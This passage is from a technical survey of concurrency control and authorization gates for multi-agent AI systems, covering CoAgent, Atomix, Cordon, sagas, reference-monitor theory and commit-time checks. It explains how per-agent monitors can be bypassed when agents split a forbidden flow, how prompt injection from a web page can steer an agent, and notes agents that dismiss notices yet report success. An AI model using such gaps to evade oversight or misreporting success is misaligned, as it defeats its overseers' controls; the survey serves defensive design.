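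Underestimating is worse, because the total can then exceed the limit. This is a particular problem with reasoning models, since providers may charge for hidden reasoning that the limit on answer length does not cover. For these models, Khan recommends relying mainly on the provider's reasoning controls.

Another option is to divide the budget among the agents at the start. Each agent can then check its own share without coordinating with the others. In Heng's test, giving the executor 14 commands and the verifier 6 kept all five teams within their limit. However, one agent cannot use what another has left over. When Khan split 60 units three ways, each agent had 20, less than the estimated 31 needed for a call, so none could make one. With a budget of 100, each had 33, and all three finished, using 69 units in total.

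Software also has to decide what to do with a reservation when a call fails or its reply is lost. *Agent libOS* (2026) describes a system for running agents. Before sending a call, the system reserves the most that the call could use. If it can establish that the call never started, it releases the reservation. If the outcome is unclear and there is no better measurement, it charges the full amount. That may waste some of the budget, but returning the amount could let another agent spend money that the first call had already used.

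The same uncertainty arises with a payment or an order sent to an outside company, which can't take part in the buyer's database transaction. Peng and Wu suggest reserving the budget first, then sending the order with an idempotency key, and keeping the reservation until the outcome is known. They have not yet built or tested this for MasuGate.

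## Coordinating whole tasks with locks, retries, notices and undo

Guards and reservations protect one effect at a time, but most tasks have several. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that books a flight, a hotel and a rental car and then emails a confirmation. If the hotel booking succeeds but the flight booking fails, the customer has a room but no flight to get there, even though the hotel booking was valid when it committed. The agent can cancel the room, perhaps for a fee, but if it had already sent the email, it couldn't recall it.

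Other agents can also change things between the steps of a task. Two agents produced the bad canary even though each of their writes was correct when it ran. A guard on a write checks the facts listed for that write, but an agent often chooses later steps based on what it read at the start. To protect the whole task, software has to control what other agents can change or see while the task is running, and what happens to earlier effects if a later step fails.

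### Taking turns, dividing files and merging copies

The simplest approach is to run one agent at a time. Each agent then starts from the state the last one left, and nothing changes while it reasons. This is slower, but parallel agents may offer less than they seem to, at least in coding. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (Lyu, Yin and Zhang, 2026) compared a single agent with one that could delegate work to parallel subagents in the same folder. On randomly drawn tasks, each to build a complete program or library, the version with subagents scored only about 1 to 5 percentage points higher on hidden tests and cost 2.6 to 3.8 times as much. At equal cost, the single agent did at least as well. The gain from subagents was larger on hard tasks, though with GPT-5.6 Sol a one-sentence instruction to begin by studying the original program recovered most of it.

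Developers who do want agents to work in parallel often give each one its own files. Lyu and colleagues cite Claude Code's agent teams, which prompt agents to do this. Separate files keep agents from overwriting each other's work, but not from relying on outdated information. *Position* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that reads a file of shared functions and starts writing a program that calls one of them. While the first agent is writing, a second agent renames that function. Neither agent touches the other's file, but the finished program calls a function that no longer exists. Dividing the files also requires knowing in advance what each agent will change, which is often impossible when agents plan as they go.

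A third approach gives each agent a separate copy of the project and merges the copies later. *Effective Strategies for Asynchronous Software Engineering Agents* (Geng and Neubig, 2026) describes one such system, CAID. A manager agent works out how the parts of a project depend on each other, and assigns a part only when everything it depends on is in the main copy. Each "engineer" agent works in its own git worktree (a separate working folder for the same repository), runs the relevant tests and submits its changes. If the changes conflict with the main copy, that engineer fetches the latest version and resolves the conflict.

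With Claude Sonnet 4.5, CAID scored 63.3% on a test of reproducing research papers, against 57.2% for a single agent. According to Yang and colleagues, agents that shared one workspace scored only 55.5%, so the separate copies seem to have helped. CAID's headline gains, of 25.6 and 14.7 points on two benchmarks, come from MiniMax 2.5, the model that scored lowest as a single agent. Although its agents worked in parallel, CAID with Sonnet took 15% longer than the single agent on the research papers, at about twice the cost, and more than twice as long on a test of writing Python libraries, at about four times the cost.

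A merge detects edits to the same lines, but it would accept both the renamed function and the program that calls its old name. Tests can catch that mistake if they run the affected code. Isolation may also be missing when a user expects it. *KISS Sorcar* (2026) describes a coding assistant that gives every task its own worktree and uses a lock so that only one merge runs at a time. But if the folder is not a git repository, the assistant works directly on the user's files. Many systems that agents change, such as production databases and running clusters, cannot be copied and merged.

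Researchers disagree about how often these problems occur. Yang and colleagues argue that many failures blamed on poor communication between agents are concurrency failures. One survey of failed runs attributed 36.9% to "inter-agent misalignment", a category they trace to stale reads and inconsistent state. Khan (2026), in *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies*, argues that such surveys mostly record errors of reasoning and coordination, and that concurrency errors hardly appear because current benchmarks rarely make agents compete for the same state. If Khan is right, the 36.9% figure is weak evidence of how common races are. Khan did reproduce a race in a widely used program, ByteDance's deer-flow, where an open bug report described a silent lost update.

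### Locking and retrying a whole task

Databases have two classical ways to make transactions serializable, and either can in principle work with an agent's entire task as one transaction. In two-phase locking, the agent locks everything it reads or writes and holds the locks until the task ends. In optimistic retry, which follows Kung and Robinson's method, the agent keeps its writes in a private buffer and restarts the whole task if anyone has changed what it read.

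Both methods suit short transactions, but an agent's task can last minutes or hours. Agents also read far more than they use. They search whole repositories or list everything in a cluster before they begin. Under either method, every item they read is a possible conflict.

Broad reads also make deadlocks likely. If two agents each list all the services in a cluster and then each try to change one, they block each other until the software stops one agent and undoes its work.

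On a live system, undoing or delaying work may be impossible. For example, an agent repairing a cluster has to apply a change and watch the result before it can choose the next step, so it cannot buffer its writes. If a deadlock then forces it to give up, its changes have already taken effect.

Yang and colleagues conclude that the better method depends on how often agents conflict and on whether waiting or repeating work adds more overhead. Khan found less overhead than researchers commonly assume. Over 1,800 sessions with GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, an optimistic method added about 8% to the tokens on one workload and no clear overhead elsewhere. Locking cost up to 1.6 times as much as no protection with GPT-4o and up to 2.3 times with Claude. But Khan treats an operation as one read, one piece of reasoning and one write, so a conflict wastes only one answer from the language model. A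 conflict at the end of a long task can waste all the work done on it.

### CoAgent: an order fixed at launch

Unlike an ordinary database transaction, a language model told that a fact has changed can work out whether the change affects its plan and, if so, redo only the steps that depended on that fact. Lyu and colleagues designed CoAgent around this ability, so it does not lock what agents read or restart their tasks. CoAgent sits between the agents and their tools and gives each agent a rank when that agent starts. The aim is for the final state to be the same as if the agents had run one after another in that order.

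Every tool has to declare which objects it reads and writes. For each object, such as a file or a service, CoAgent lists the writes in order of the agents' ranks, whatever order they arrived in. When an agent reads the object, it gets the value left by its own writes and those of agents ranked before it:

FilteredRead(j, o) = M(o, σ_j)

Here σ_j is the rank of agent j, and M(o, σ_j) is the state of object o after all writes up to that rank. Suppose agent A ranks first and agent B second. If B has already edited a file when A opens it, A gets the file without B's edit. CoAgent may have a saved copy to give A. If the state can't be copied, CoAgent can use the recorded result of an earlier read, or undo B's write before A reads.

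The filter cannot help when A changes something B has already read. CoAgent then adds a notice with the new value to B's context before B's next step. B decides whether the change matters and, if it does, repairs whatever depended on the old value.

Notices go only from earlier-ranked agents to later-ranked ones. To see why, suppose x and y both start at 8. A must set x to half of y, and B must set y to half of x. Both read 8 and write 4. If each agent received a notice of the other's write, each would halve its number again and trigger another notice, in an endless loop. With A ranked first, only B gets a notice that x is now 4, and it changes y to 2. The result, x = 4 and y = 2, is the same as if A had finished before B began.

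Writes take effect immediately, so A's write to an object may arrive after B's when it should have come first. If B replaced the value outright, B's value would have been the final one anyway, so CoAgent records A's write without applying it. If B's write built on the earlier value, for example by adding an item to a list, CoAgent undoes B's write, applies A's and then reapplies B's.

This works only if CoAgent can undo a write, so each tool has a preparation step that saves whatever the undo will need. For example, a tool that deletes a database first saves a copy of its contents. Some actions, such as sending an email or making a payment, can't be undone, so CoAgent holds them until every agent with an earlier rank has finished. An email from the tenth agent may have to wait for nine others, even if their work is unrelated.

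The researchers prove that once all the agents have finished and no notices are pending, the result matches the fixed order. Until then, people and programs outside CoAgent may see values that it later undoes. The proof also makes three assumptions about the agents:

- An agent succeeds at its task when it runs alone from a suitable starting state.
- It acts only through registered tools, which do only what they declare, and it takes in each notice before its next action.
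- When it receives a notice, it correctly judges whether its plan is affected and repairs exactly the steps that are.

### Ten workloads built to conflict

Lyu and colleagues tested CoAgent on ten pairs of tasks, running each pair ten times. They took the first task in each pair from an existing benchmark of office work or cloud-service repair and wrote the second to conflict with it. They counted a run as correct if its outcome matched that of doing the two tasks one after the other, in either order. All the agents ran on DeepSeek V4 Flash, an inexpensive model.

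| Method | Correct outcomes | Speed relative to taking turns | Tokens relative to taking turns | Typical problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taking turns | Reference | 1.0× | 1.0× | No parallel work |
| No coordination | 13% of trials | About 1.5× | About the same | Conflicts go unnoticed |
| Two-phase locking | Far more than with no coordination | 1.04× | Substantially more | 0.81 deadlocks per trial |
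| Optimistic retry | Far more than with no coordination | 0.93× | 1.83× | 0.95 restarts per trial |
| CoAgent | About 5% below taking turns | 1.4× | 1.15× | Some agents misjudged notices |

Locking and retry made the results much more reliable but lost almost all the benefit of running in parallel. Retry was slower than running the agents one at a time. CoAgent kept most of the speed but used slightly more tokens.

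Every pair was built to conflict, so the 13% does not estimate how often uncoordinated agents succeed in practice. The large gap between CoAgent and the classical methods also depends on that choice, because optimistic retry seldom has to restart anything when conflicts are rare. The tests also applied locking and retry to whole tasks, the least favorable way to use them. A developer who guards only the final write avoids most of this overhead, but protects only the facts checked by that write.

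The canary case, one of the ten pairs, shows where each method loses time. Running the agents in turn took 50.2 seconds. Running them without coordination took 31.8 seconds but left the bad image in place. With locking, the two agents deadlocked after about 16 seconds. The agent preparing the canary lost its work, waited and started over, and the run took 53.1 seconds. With optimistic retry, the same agent found out only at the end that its information was outdated, and the run took 63.7 seconds. Under CoAgent, the canary agent received a notice as soon as the other agent repaired the image. It fixed the canary with one command 6.4 seconds later, and the run took 32.8 seconds.

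CoAgent's need for declared tools is a practical obstacle, because many agents work through a command line, where a command can read or change almost anything. To address this, a second agent, the ToolSmith, writes new tools on request, including their declarations and undo steps. It can inspect the system but not change it. Over 71 cloud repair and diagnosis tasks, the ToolSmith built 25 tools, 12 of which made changes, and it found a way to undo all 12. An agent using these tools completed 63 of the tasks, while one with an ordinary command line completed 45. The tools seem to have helped mainly by suggesting what to look at. The experiment did not test conflicts between agents or establish how many errors the ToolSmith makes when it declares what a tool reads or changes. An undeclared read or write would break the second assumption of the proof.

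### Atomix: delaying the moment an effect becomes final

CoAgent lets most writes take effect and corrects them later. Atomix, from February 2026, separates carrying out an action from making it final. While an agent works, Atomix records the agent's reads and effects. When the agent's current batch of work is complete, the software that runs the agent "seals" the transaction so that nothing more can be added to it. Atomix then waits until all earlier work on the same resources has finished before it commits or aborts the transaction.

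What happens in the meantime depends on the kind of effect.

| Kind of effect | While the agent works | On commit | On abort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible, such as a hotel booking | Atomix makes the booking | The booking stands | Atomix cancels it |
| Can be delayed, such as a change to a local file | Atomix stores the change | Atomix applies it | Atomix discards it |
| Irreversible, such as an email | Atomix holds the email and tells the agent it is queued | Atomix sends it | Atomix discards it |

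To decide when a transaction may commit, Atomix numbers transactions in order and keeps a marker, called a frontier, for each resource. The frontier advances to a given number only when every transaction with a lower number that touches the resource has either committed or aborted. A transaction T with number e(T) can commit when

frontier(r) ≥ e(T) for every resource r that T has read or may change.

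Suppose transactions 5 and 6 both involve the same customer order. In Atomix, transaction 6 cannot commit until 5 has finished. If 5 changes something that 6 has read, Atomix aborts 6 and runs it again. A transaction that involves only other orders doesn't have to wait, whereas CoAgent holds an irreversible action until every agent with an earlier rank has finished.

Mohammadi and colleagues tested how different methods handle irreversible actions, using 500 emails that should not have been sent, for example because a step had failed or the email relied on outdated information. Without protection, all 500 went out. Undoing steps after a failure let 400 through, restoring an earlier checkpoint let 200 through, and Atomix let none through. Every method delivered all 500 emails in a matching set that should have been sent. Two older techniques also blocked all the bad emails once the researchers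 had written special code for the email tool.

When several agents competed for the same customer orders, Atomix prevented conflicting changes without making agents wait. Locking each call separately allowed almost five violations per run, because the agent held no lock while planning. Holding a lock for the whole workflow prevented the violations but added a wait of about 112 milliseconds, which grew when a real model did the planning.

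Atomix's lead was much smaller in a test that combined competition, faults and irreversible actions. When the researchers injected faults at 10% of the possible points, 84% of Atomix's runs were clean, compared with 82% for optimistic retry, 81% for a workflow lock and 79% for one of the older techniques. These differences are too small to be evidence that Atomix is more reliable. Its clearer advantages are that it avoids waiting for a lock, avoids the rejected commits of optimistic retry, and needs less code for each tool.

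All of this relies on correct tool descriptions. In a test that deliberately mislabelled emails as reversible, 300 of the 500 unwanted emails went out. If a tool's description names too many resources, agents wait unnecessarily, but if it leaves one out, Atomix can miss a conflict. Atomix also can't ensure that two irreversible actions succeed or fail together. If one email goes out and another keeps failing, it can only record what happened.

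A transaction in Atomix usually covers one phase in which an agent reads, plans and acts, rather than a long task, so a retry repeats little work. But an agent may rely in a later phase on something it read in an earlier one. Lyu and colleagues point out that Atomix's guarantee does not cover information carried between phases or make whole tasks serializable.

### Sagas, shadow copies and "semantic" transactions

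Atomix cancels reversible actions using the saga, an idea Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed in 1987. A saga splits a long transaction into short ones that each commit separately, and pairs each with a compensating transaction that reverses it. If the fourth step fails, the software runs the compensations for the third, second and first, in that order.

A saga handles tasks that stop halfway, but it does not isolate them from other agents, which can see and act on a booking before the saga cancels it. Compensation may also leave side effects, such as a cancellation fee, and some steps cannot be compensated.

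Chang and Geng (2025), in *SagaLLM*, apply the pattern to teams of agents. Their system records what each step did, what it depended on and how to reverse it, and separate agents check the results. They say that SagaLLM relaxes atomicity and isolation, but also that concurrent workflows should end as if they had run one after another in some order. Lyu and colleagues object that the paper neither provides a mechanism to enforce this for several agents nor proves it. The experiments tested planning rather than concurrency, so they don't show what happens when two agents try to book the last room. In one experiment, after a late flight disrupted plans for a family dinner, Claude 3.7 produced a new schedule that left the oven unattended, despite a rule against it. SagaLLM is meant to catch such mistakes by keeping the rules outside the model's context.

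*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different gap in checks on single actions. In its example, an agent investigating an outage reads logs that contain a secret key, summarizes them and prepares a message for a team channel. Each step is reasonable, but together they could leak the key. Cordon keeps the agent's file changes in a shadow copy, holds outgoing messages in a queue, and records which results came from which sources. At the end of the task, it checks everything together against the user's current intent, the agent's current permissions and the current policy. If the task passes, Cordon applies the file changes and releases the messages.

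In 45 workflows that the researchers designed to contain such risks, Cordon stopped every harmful effect, while stand-ins for existing defenses stopped 14. After Cordon rolled back failed work, agents could resume their tasks in all 15 trials. They could not resume in any after git's ordinary restore command, because it left new files behind. Cordon guarantees rollback only for local changes that pass through it. Once it has released a message, it can only record the release and help with any repair. The evaluation did not include agents competing for the same state, so it provides no evidence about races between them.

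In *Agentic Transaction*, Sun, Wang and Li (2026) propose agent versions of the four ACID guarantees for databases: atomicity, consistency, isolation and durability. Their "semantic isolation" requires concurrent work to match some execution that a declared policy allows, so its strength depends on the policy. They built a data analysis agent that explores the data, runs code, checks the result and keeps only work that passes. On 104 tasks, it scored 74.6%, against 64.0% for Claude Code with the same model.

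When the researchers switched off isolation, the score on one group of tasks fell from 90.0% to 78.3%. But this isolation separated an agent's failed attempts from its own later work. The researchers list how several agents can safely share tools and state as an open problem.

| Design | When effects take place | Protection from other agents | What it can undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoAgent | At once, except irreversible ones | Whole tasks match a fixed order, if the agents and tools meet the assumptions | Writes with a registered undo step |
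| Atomix | At once if reversible, otherwise on commit | Conflicting work settles in order, usually one phase at a time | Reversible actions, though others may have seen them |
| SagaLLM | As each step commits | Stated as a goal, without a mechanism to enforce it | Steps with a compensating action |
| Cordon | At the end of the task | Not tested | Local changes made through Cordon |
| Agentic Transaction | After each cycle passes its checks | Depends on a declared policy; not tested between agents | An agent's own failed steps |

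### Who decides whether a conflict matters

When one agent changes something another has read, CoAgent tells the second agent and lets it decide what to do, while Atomix aborts the work and runs it again. Mohammadi and colleagues say they do not trust the agent to perform concurrency control.

Asking the agent is useful because most overlaps are harmless. If one agent adds a line to a log that another has read, the second agent's plan is usually unaffected. Software that tracks only which objects changed can't distinguish this from a serious conflict, so it has to block or repeat work that was fine. The agent can also make a small repair, as in the canary case, where it changed one setting and kept everything else.

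The objection to notices is that the guarantee then depends on the model's judgment. In five of CoAgent's 100 trials, an agent received a notice and misjudged whether it mattered. At that rate, an operator who ran ten independent pairs of tasks like these would have about a 40% chance of at least one wrong outcome. The errors would also be hard to detect, because an agent that dismisses a notice carries on and reports success. When software wrongly refuses a write, the agent at least receives an error, though some models just retry. Lyu and colleagues expect stronger models to judge notices better, which is plausible because they used an inexpensive model. But in the CommitGate tests, models varied widely in how they responded to notices.

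Yang and colleagues also doubt that capable models are enough. They argue that nobody can debug or audit coordination that exists only in a model's weights, and that instructions to be careful about other agents give weak guarantees. Their objection applies only partly to CoAgent, which detects conflicts and reorders writes in ordinary code and leaves the model to decide only whether an outdated reading affects its plan. Yang and colleagues also reject the idea that developers can simply apply database locks and transactions to agents, because repeating an agent's reasoning costs so much. They suggest that a refusal could include an explanation of what changed, so that the agent can adapt.

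Software that makes the decision still depends on human judgment, because someone has to tell it which conditions matter. In tests by Zheng and colleagues, predicate guards missed the dangers that nobody had listed. Atomix checks such conditions only if developers add a check before the commit. ATR, the system that rechecks a pending refund when a record changes, runs the test in code and involves the agent only when it needs a new plan. An agent's misjudgment then can't override a written condition, but the system still misses any danger that appears in neither the conditions nor the agent's reasoning.

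## When a gate on single actions can be sound

Keeping a whole task correct is hard because the outcome can depend on anything the agent read along the way. Checking single actions is a narrower problem, and researchers have proved some results about when a gate can do it reliably. A gate is sound if no effect it controls violates the policy in force when that effect commits. Soundness is relative to the written policy, so a sound gate will let through a harmful action that no rule forbids.

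A gate that blocks every action is sound but useless. Avoiding blocks on benign actions is a separate property, and published standards differ in how they treat it. Policy-state serializability, the standard that Peng and Wu set for concurrent actions, partly includes it. Each refusal must match what the rules would have decided at that point in the serial order, so a gate that refused everything would fail. Commit-time authorization restricts only the effects that commit, so *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* treats the blocking of benign actions separately. In its model, the service that makes the change proceeds whenever at least one complete, current justification exists.

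That result holds only if the service repeats the search for a justification. Suppose a gate selects approval 3, and the owner then revokes it while approval 4 for the same change is still in effect. If the service checks only approval 3, it refuses a permitted change, whereas searching again would find approval 4.

### What a monitor can enforce

The theory of such gates is much older than language models. It includes the idea of a reference monitor, a component that allows or denies every attempt by a person or program to reach a resource. This idea goes back to *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report for the US Air Force. Every attempt must go through the monitor, a requirement called complete mediation. The monitor must also be tamper-proof and small enough for people to verify.

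Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, worked out which rules a monitor of this kind can enforce. The monitor watches a system one step at a time and stops it before a step that would break the rule. It has no information about what the system will do later or might have done instead. Schneider proved that such a monitor can enforce only safety properties, which are rules that some bad event never happens. If an execution σ breaks a safety property Γ, then after some number of steps i it is already beyond repair, whatever steps τ come next:

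σ ∉ Γ ⇒ ∃i ∀τ: σ[..i]τ ∉ Γ

Here σ[..i] means the first i steps of σ. A ban on sending messages after reading a file is a safety property. The monitor only has to record whether the system has read a file and, if so, block any message. Basin and colleagues (2012) note that access rules based on past actions belong to this class.

Other rules are not safety properties. "Nobody waits forever for a resource" is not one, because at any given moment the wait could still end. Setting a fixed maximum wait would make it one. A ban on information flowing from one variable to another is not one either, because whether a value reveals anything depends on what it would have been in other runs, and a monitor observes only one run. Monitors designed to prevent leaks therefore enforce a stricter rule, which may also stop harmless actions.

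Agents' gates usually enforce rules such as "never exceed the budget" or "never write after a revocation". These are safety properties, so Schneider's result does not rule out enforcing them with a monitor. Nor does it guarantee a working gate, since some safety properties cannot be enforced this way. Schneider's model also has no gap between check and use, because the monitor checks the step that the system is about to take. A gate on tool calls, however, checks a proposed action, and other agents' effects may commit before that action does.

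Schneider's monitors stop the whole program, while an agent's gate usually blocks one call and lets the agent continue. The later paper *More Enforceable Security Policies* analyzes monitors that can suppress an action without ending the program or insert actions of their own. Schneider had seen no material difference between stopping a program and replacing a forbidden step with an acceptable one. Both kinds of monitor can evaluate only what they observe.

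### One agent's gate and a rule about all agents

Schneider showed that several monitors watching a system together enforce all of their separate rules and nothing more. Suppose each agent has its own gate, and each gate enforces the ban on sending messages after reading a file. Agent A reads a secret file and passes the contents to agent B, which sends them out. Neither gate blocks its agent, because A's gate detects no message and B's gate detects no file read. Both gates work correctly, but the two agents together break the rule. A shared budget can fail in the same way.

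*When AI Agents Commit* (He and Yu, September 2026) proves a lemma that explains why a cleverer gate can't fix this. If two histories look identical to the gate, but the proposed action is allowed in the first and forbidden in the second, a gate that approves the action in the first will also approve it in the second. Randomizing the decision doesn't help, since any random choice that leads to approval in one history does so in the other. The gate can avoid approving a forbidden action only by refusing in both. In the example, B's gate receives the same information whether or not A has read the file.

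One remedy is a stricter rule that each gate can enforce alone, such as a ban on all messages. Schneider observes that enforcing a stricter rule also enforces the original, but may stop executions that the original allows. Dividing a budget into fixed shares is another such rule, with the same drawback.

Alternatively, one gate can monitor all the agents. In Schneider's theory, the monitored system can be a single program or everything that runs, so such a gate can enforce rules about all the agents together. It can still check one action at a time, provided it has the shared facts on which the rule depends, such as the team's total spending, and those facts remain true until the effect commits.

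### Why more checks do not help

The negative result about separate checks comes from the old file race, in which a privileged program checks a user's permission with `access` and then calls `open`. Programmers had long believed that no combination of ordinary calls could make this safe. Dean and Hu (2004), in *Fixing Races for Fun and Profit*, stated the belief precisely and proved it. They made three assumptions:

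- The program can find out whether the user should have access only through `access` or another check based on the path name, not through a file descriptor.
- No call that checks permission also returns, in the same atomic step, a descriptor or other unchangeable identifier for the file.
- An attacker can win every race against the program.

Under these assumptions, no program is secure against the race, however many checks it makes. The proof treats the program as a sequence of permission checks and other calls. An attacker who controls the timing can point every check at a permitted file and every other call at the same forbidden one. Every check then succeeds and the other calls give consistent results, so the program has no inconsistency to detect.

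Dean and Hu point out that the argument applies beyond files, to any case where no atomic operation both checks a thing and acquires it, provided the attacker can win the races. This includes a gate that approves a tool call and then leaves the tool to act separately. Adding a second gate or using a more accurate model does not remove the race, because each new check is still separate from the action.

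Two of the assumptions suggest repairs. One is to have the kernel let `open` apply the user's own permissions, so that checking and opening are a single step. The other is to have the kernel check the user's access from a descriptor, so that the program can open the file first and then check the object it opened. Both repairs require changing the operating system, which Dean and Hu wanted to avoid.

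Their probabilistic defense weakened the third assumption instead. With k extra rounds of checking and opening, an attacker with probability p of winning each race would succeed with a probability of about

p^(2k+1)

if the races were independent. The next year, Borisov, Johnson and colleagues (2005), in a reply with the same main title, reported attacks that defeated both this defense and a stronger randomized version.

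When changes happen only by chance, as in the timed tests by Zheng and colleagues, a separate check may fail rarely enough to be acceptable for low-stakes, reversible actions, but it is not strictly sound.

### Two theorems about checking at the commit

MasuGate and commit-time authorization avoid the negative result by joining the check to the effect. Each comes with a theorem.

MasuGate's theorem concerns whole histories. It states that every concurrent run is policy-state serializable if the rules are in MasuGate's restricted language, the services declare their shared facts completely, and the system protects those facts until each decision takes effect. For an operation i, complete declaration means

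R_i^P ∪ R_i^E ∪ W_i^E ⊆ scopes_i

where R_i^P is what the rules read, R_i^E and W_i^E are what the effect reads and writes, and scopes_i is what MasuGate protects.

In a written proof, Peng and Wu order operations by when each one's effect commits or MasuGate records its refusal. Any other effect that could have changed a fact behind the decision must share a scope with the operation, so MasuGate does not let it come between the check and the commit. The recorded decision is therefore the one the rules would give at that point in the order.

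*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* proves a theorem about commit-time authorization in Lean, a system in which a computer checks every step of a proof. In one indivisible step at each commit, the service searches the available justifications against the current state and makes the change. Between commits, other parties may revoke approvals, change resource versions, cancel lines of work or replace the state entirely. If the log of commits starts empty and no write bypasses the service, every change in the log had a complete, valid justification when it committed. If the policy also requires a resource version, and the services issue their claims honestly under unique identifiers, each change also had a live approval given for the version current at that time.

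Neither theorem requires the agent to be competent or honest. A malicious web page may lead the agent to propose something forbidden, but the agent cannot alter the facts or write to the protected record directly. CoAgent's proof, by contrast, assumes that agents judge notices correctly.

The theorems make similar demands on everything else.

| Premise | MasuGate | Commit-time authorization |
|---|---|---|
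| Complete mediation | Every governed effect, and every change to the facts that the rules consult, goes through MasuGate | Every protected effect goes through the service that checks it |
| Atomic check and effect | The facts stay locked or reserved, or MasuGate validates them again, before the effect commits | The service checks the justification and makes the change in one step |
| Every relevant fact declared | Each lookup and effect names all the shared facts it touches | The policy lists every condition on which authority depends |
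| Trusted sources | The service that owns the facts reports and updates them correctly | Services that sign claims are honest and never reuse an identifier |

MasuGate has to mediate more operations than commit-time authorization does, because a lock only constrains processes that acquire it. With commit-time authorization, a revocation can come from any source, as long as the service can read it in the same atomic step as the write. If another service holds the approval, an authority reservation gives only a weaker, time-limited guarantee.

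### What fails without each premise

The Lean development includes 20 counterexamples that show the limits of its checks and assumptions. Without complete mediation, a write that bypasses the service commits without any justification. Peng and Wu say such writes are likely to come from direct database changes, administrators' scripts and other tools that alter the same facts. Their guarantee covers these writes only if they follow the same locking rules.

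Unless the check and the action are a single atomic step, a gate can select a valid approval, the owner can revoke it, and the service can still apply it. The budget race is the same failure, except that the total changes after the check instead of the approval.

*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* also tested this premise in running code by adding CommitGate to Atomix, the system that delays commits until earlier work has finished. It compared two setups, with ten attempts to publish a change in each. When the final step checked only the resource, all ten went through, six of them without authority. When CommitGate checked the approval and the write checked it again in the same transaction, the four authorized changes went through and the other six failed. In two of those six, the approval was still valid when CommitGate checked it, and only the check inside the transaction stopped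 the write. Atomix had correctly established in every case that the work was ready to commit, but that did not mean the change was authorized.

If the policy omits a relevant fact, even an atomic service permits forbidden effects, as happened with the five hazards missing from the predicate guard. He and Yu prove this in general by considering two runs that agree on every fact the gate tests but differ in one it doesn't test. The gate treats both runs the same way, though the action may be valid in only one. MasuGate rejects a lookup or effect that has no declaration of its shared facts, but it doesn't reject one whose declaration is incomplete.

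Without trusted sources, evidence pooling becomes possible again, for example when a service gives two approvals the same identifier.

Complete declaration is probably the hardest premise to establish. Developers can remove other programs' permission to write, and can inspect a transaction to see whether it contains both the check and the effect. A test can reveal a fact missing from the declared list if someone thinks to change that fact, but passing any number of tests doesn't show that the list is complete.

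### Protecting everything the agent was shown

MasuGate and commit-time authorization protect the facts named in a policy, but an agent may have based its decision on other facts. He and Yu describe an agent that reads stock levels, a vendor's certificate, a spending policy and a manager's approval before it orders supplies. Their proposed condition, strict cognitive serializability, covers all these inputs, whether or not the policy mentions them.

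The condition has two main parts. First, the committed database changes must be equivalent to making them one at a time in some order. Second, for each change, there must be a single moment when everything shown to the agent while it reasoned, including the policy, is unchanged, and those facts must stay protected from then until the effect is durable. It must be a single moment because checking the facts one after another could combine values that were never true at the same time.

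A trusted component records every input before the agent receives it, so the method does not rely on the model to report what influenced it. The record stores an item's content separately from whether it still applies, because an issuer can replace a certificate with a newer one while the old certificate's text stays the same. Comparing the text would miss that change.

Strict cognitive serializability requires more than soundness does. In the canary case, it would have stopped agent A's first repair because the list of services the agent had seen was out of date.

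The drawback is that a change to an irrelevant input also blocks the action. In He and Yu's experiment, when a fifth of transactions had an outside input change, the strict version committed 80.1% of all transactions and rejected the rest. Their weaker version, effect-compatible admission, committed 92.8%. It lets inputs change if the same action passes a test, written in advance, under all the current values. The test must consider the values together. Suppose a company has 20 units on order, a cap of 100, and a proposal for 60 more. The order still fits if the existing total rises to 35, or if the cap falls to 80, but not if both happen.

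He and Yu prove that their design satisfies the strict condition under seven assumptions, including complete recording of inputs, participation by every writer, and reliable outside services. No proof checker has verified the proof. It relies on each transaction taking all its locks before it reads any protected state and holding them until the effect is durable. The one-at-a-time order is then the order in which transactions finish taking their locks. For the weaker version, the guarantee covers only the final action, not the reasoning that led to it.

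The experimental evidence is less convincing. The paper reports that a prototype handled all 28 prepared histories correctly in 100 runs of each. In one history, an agent orders 60 units when the existing total has risen to 45 and the cap has fallen to 80. This order is invalid under the paper's own definitions because it would bring the total to 105. Yet the results list it as correctly admitted in every run of the weaker version, on the grounds that 60 + 45 is at most 80. Either the report of the test is wrong or the prototype exceeded the cap, so the results don't support the claim that it prevented every anomaly.

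The speed figures also call for caution, because the reported peak of 1,842 transactions a second with 32 workers apparently leaves out the time spent reasoning. If each worker reasoned for the stated average of 1.4 seconds per transaction, 32 workers could finish only about 23 transactions a second. The measured commit time, 3.22 milliseconds on average, is more plausible and would be small next to the reasoning time.

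### Mail, payments and outside services

All these guarantees are strongest when the facts and the effect belong to one database. They can weaken when an outside service holds a fact that the decision needs or carries out the effect.

For outside facts, He and Yu list three ways to keep a fact valid through the commit. The outside service can take part in a joint commit, in which every participant prepares and then all commit or abort together. It can issue a grant that promises to keep an exact fact unchanged until the agent's effect is durable. Or it can certify that the fact will hold for a fixed period. If the period runs from ℓ⁻ to ℓ⁺, clocks are within ε of the true time, and the commit starts at time t and takes at most b, a certificate is sufficient if

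ℓ⁻ + 2ε ≤ t and t + b + 2ε ≤ ℓ⁺

An expiry date alone does not meet this condition, because the fact may stop being true before then. An ordinary database timeout does not prove the maximum duration b either.

If a reply is lost, CommitGate's authority reservation still expires, which ends the uncertainty. He and Yu's grant stays in force until the outside service receives proof that the effect committed or never can. This protects the decision, but a lost message could leave the fact frozen indefinitely, which may be unacceptable to an owner who needs to revoke permission quickly.

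Effects outside the database are harder to handle because a database cannot commit its own record and a bank's payment in one step unless the bank takes part. The usual workaround is an outbox, where the transaction stores a message alongside its other changes and a separate program sends it later, perhaps more than once. The recipient then needs an idempotency key to avoid acting twice. He and Yu use this method and acknowledge that the remote effect is not part of their atomic transaction.

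An outbox also creates a check-use gap, like the one that affected OpenClaw's queued commands. The facts the gate checked may be true when the database stores a payment request but change before the program sends it. Checking again just before sending shortens this gap but does not close it.

*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* places the final check at the last point where the system can still withhold an effect. For an email, that is when it is sent. The paper's guarantee does not cover information that has already got out, or recovery after a failure. Peng and Wu leave designing a protocol for outside effects to future work. Until one exists, they write, a deployment that needs the full guarantee should refuse a service that cannot support it, or state that the guarantee is weaker.

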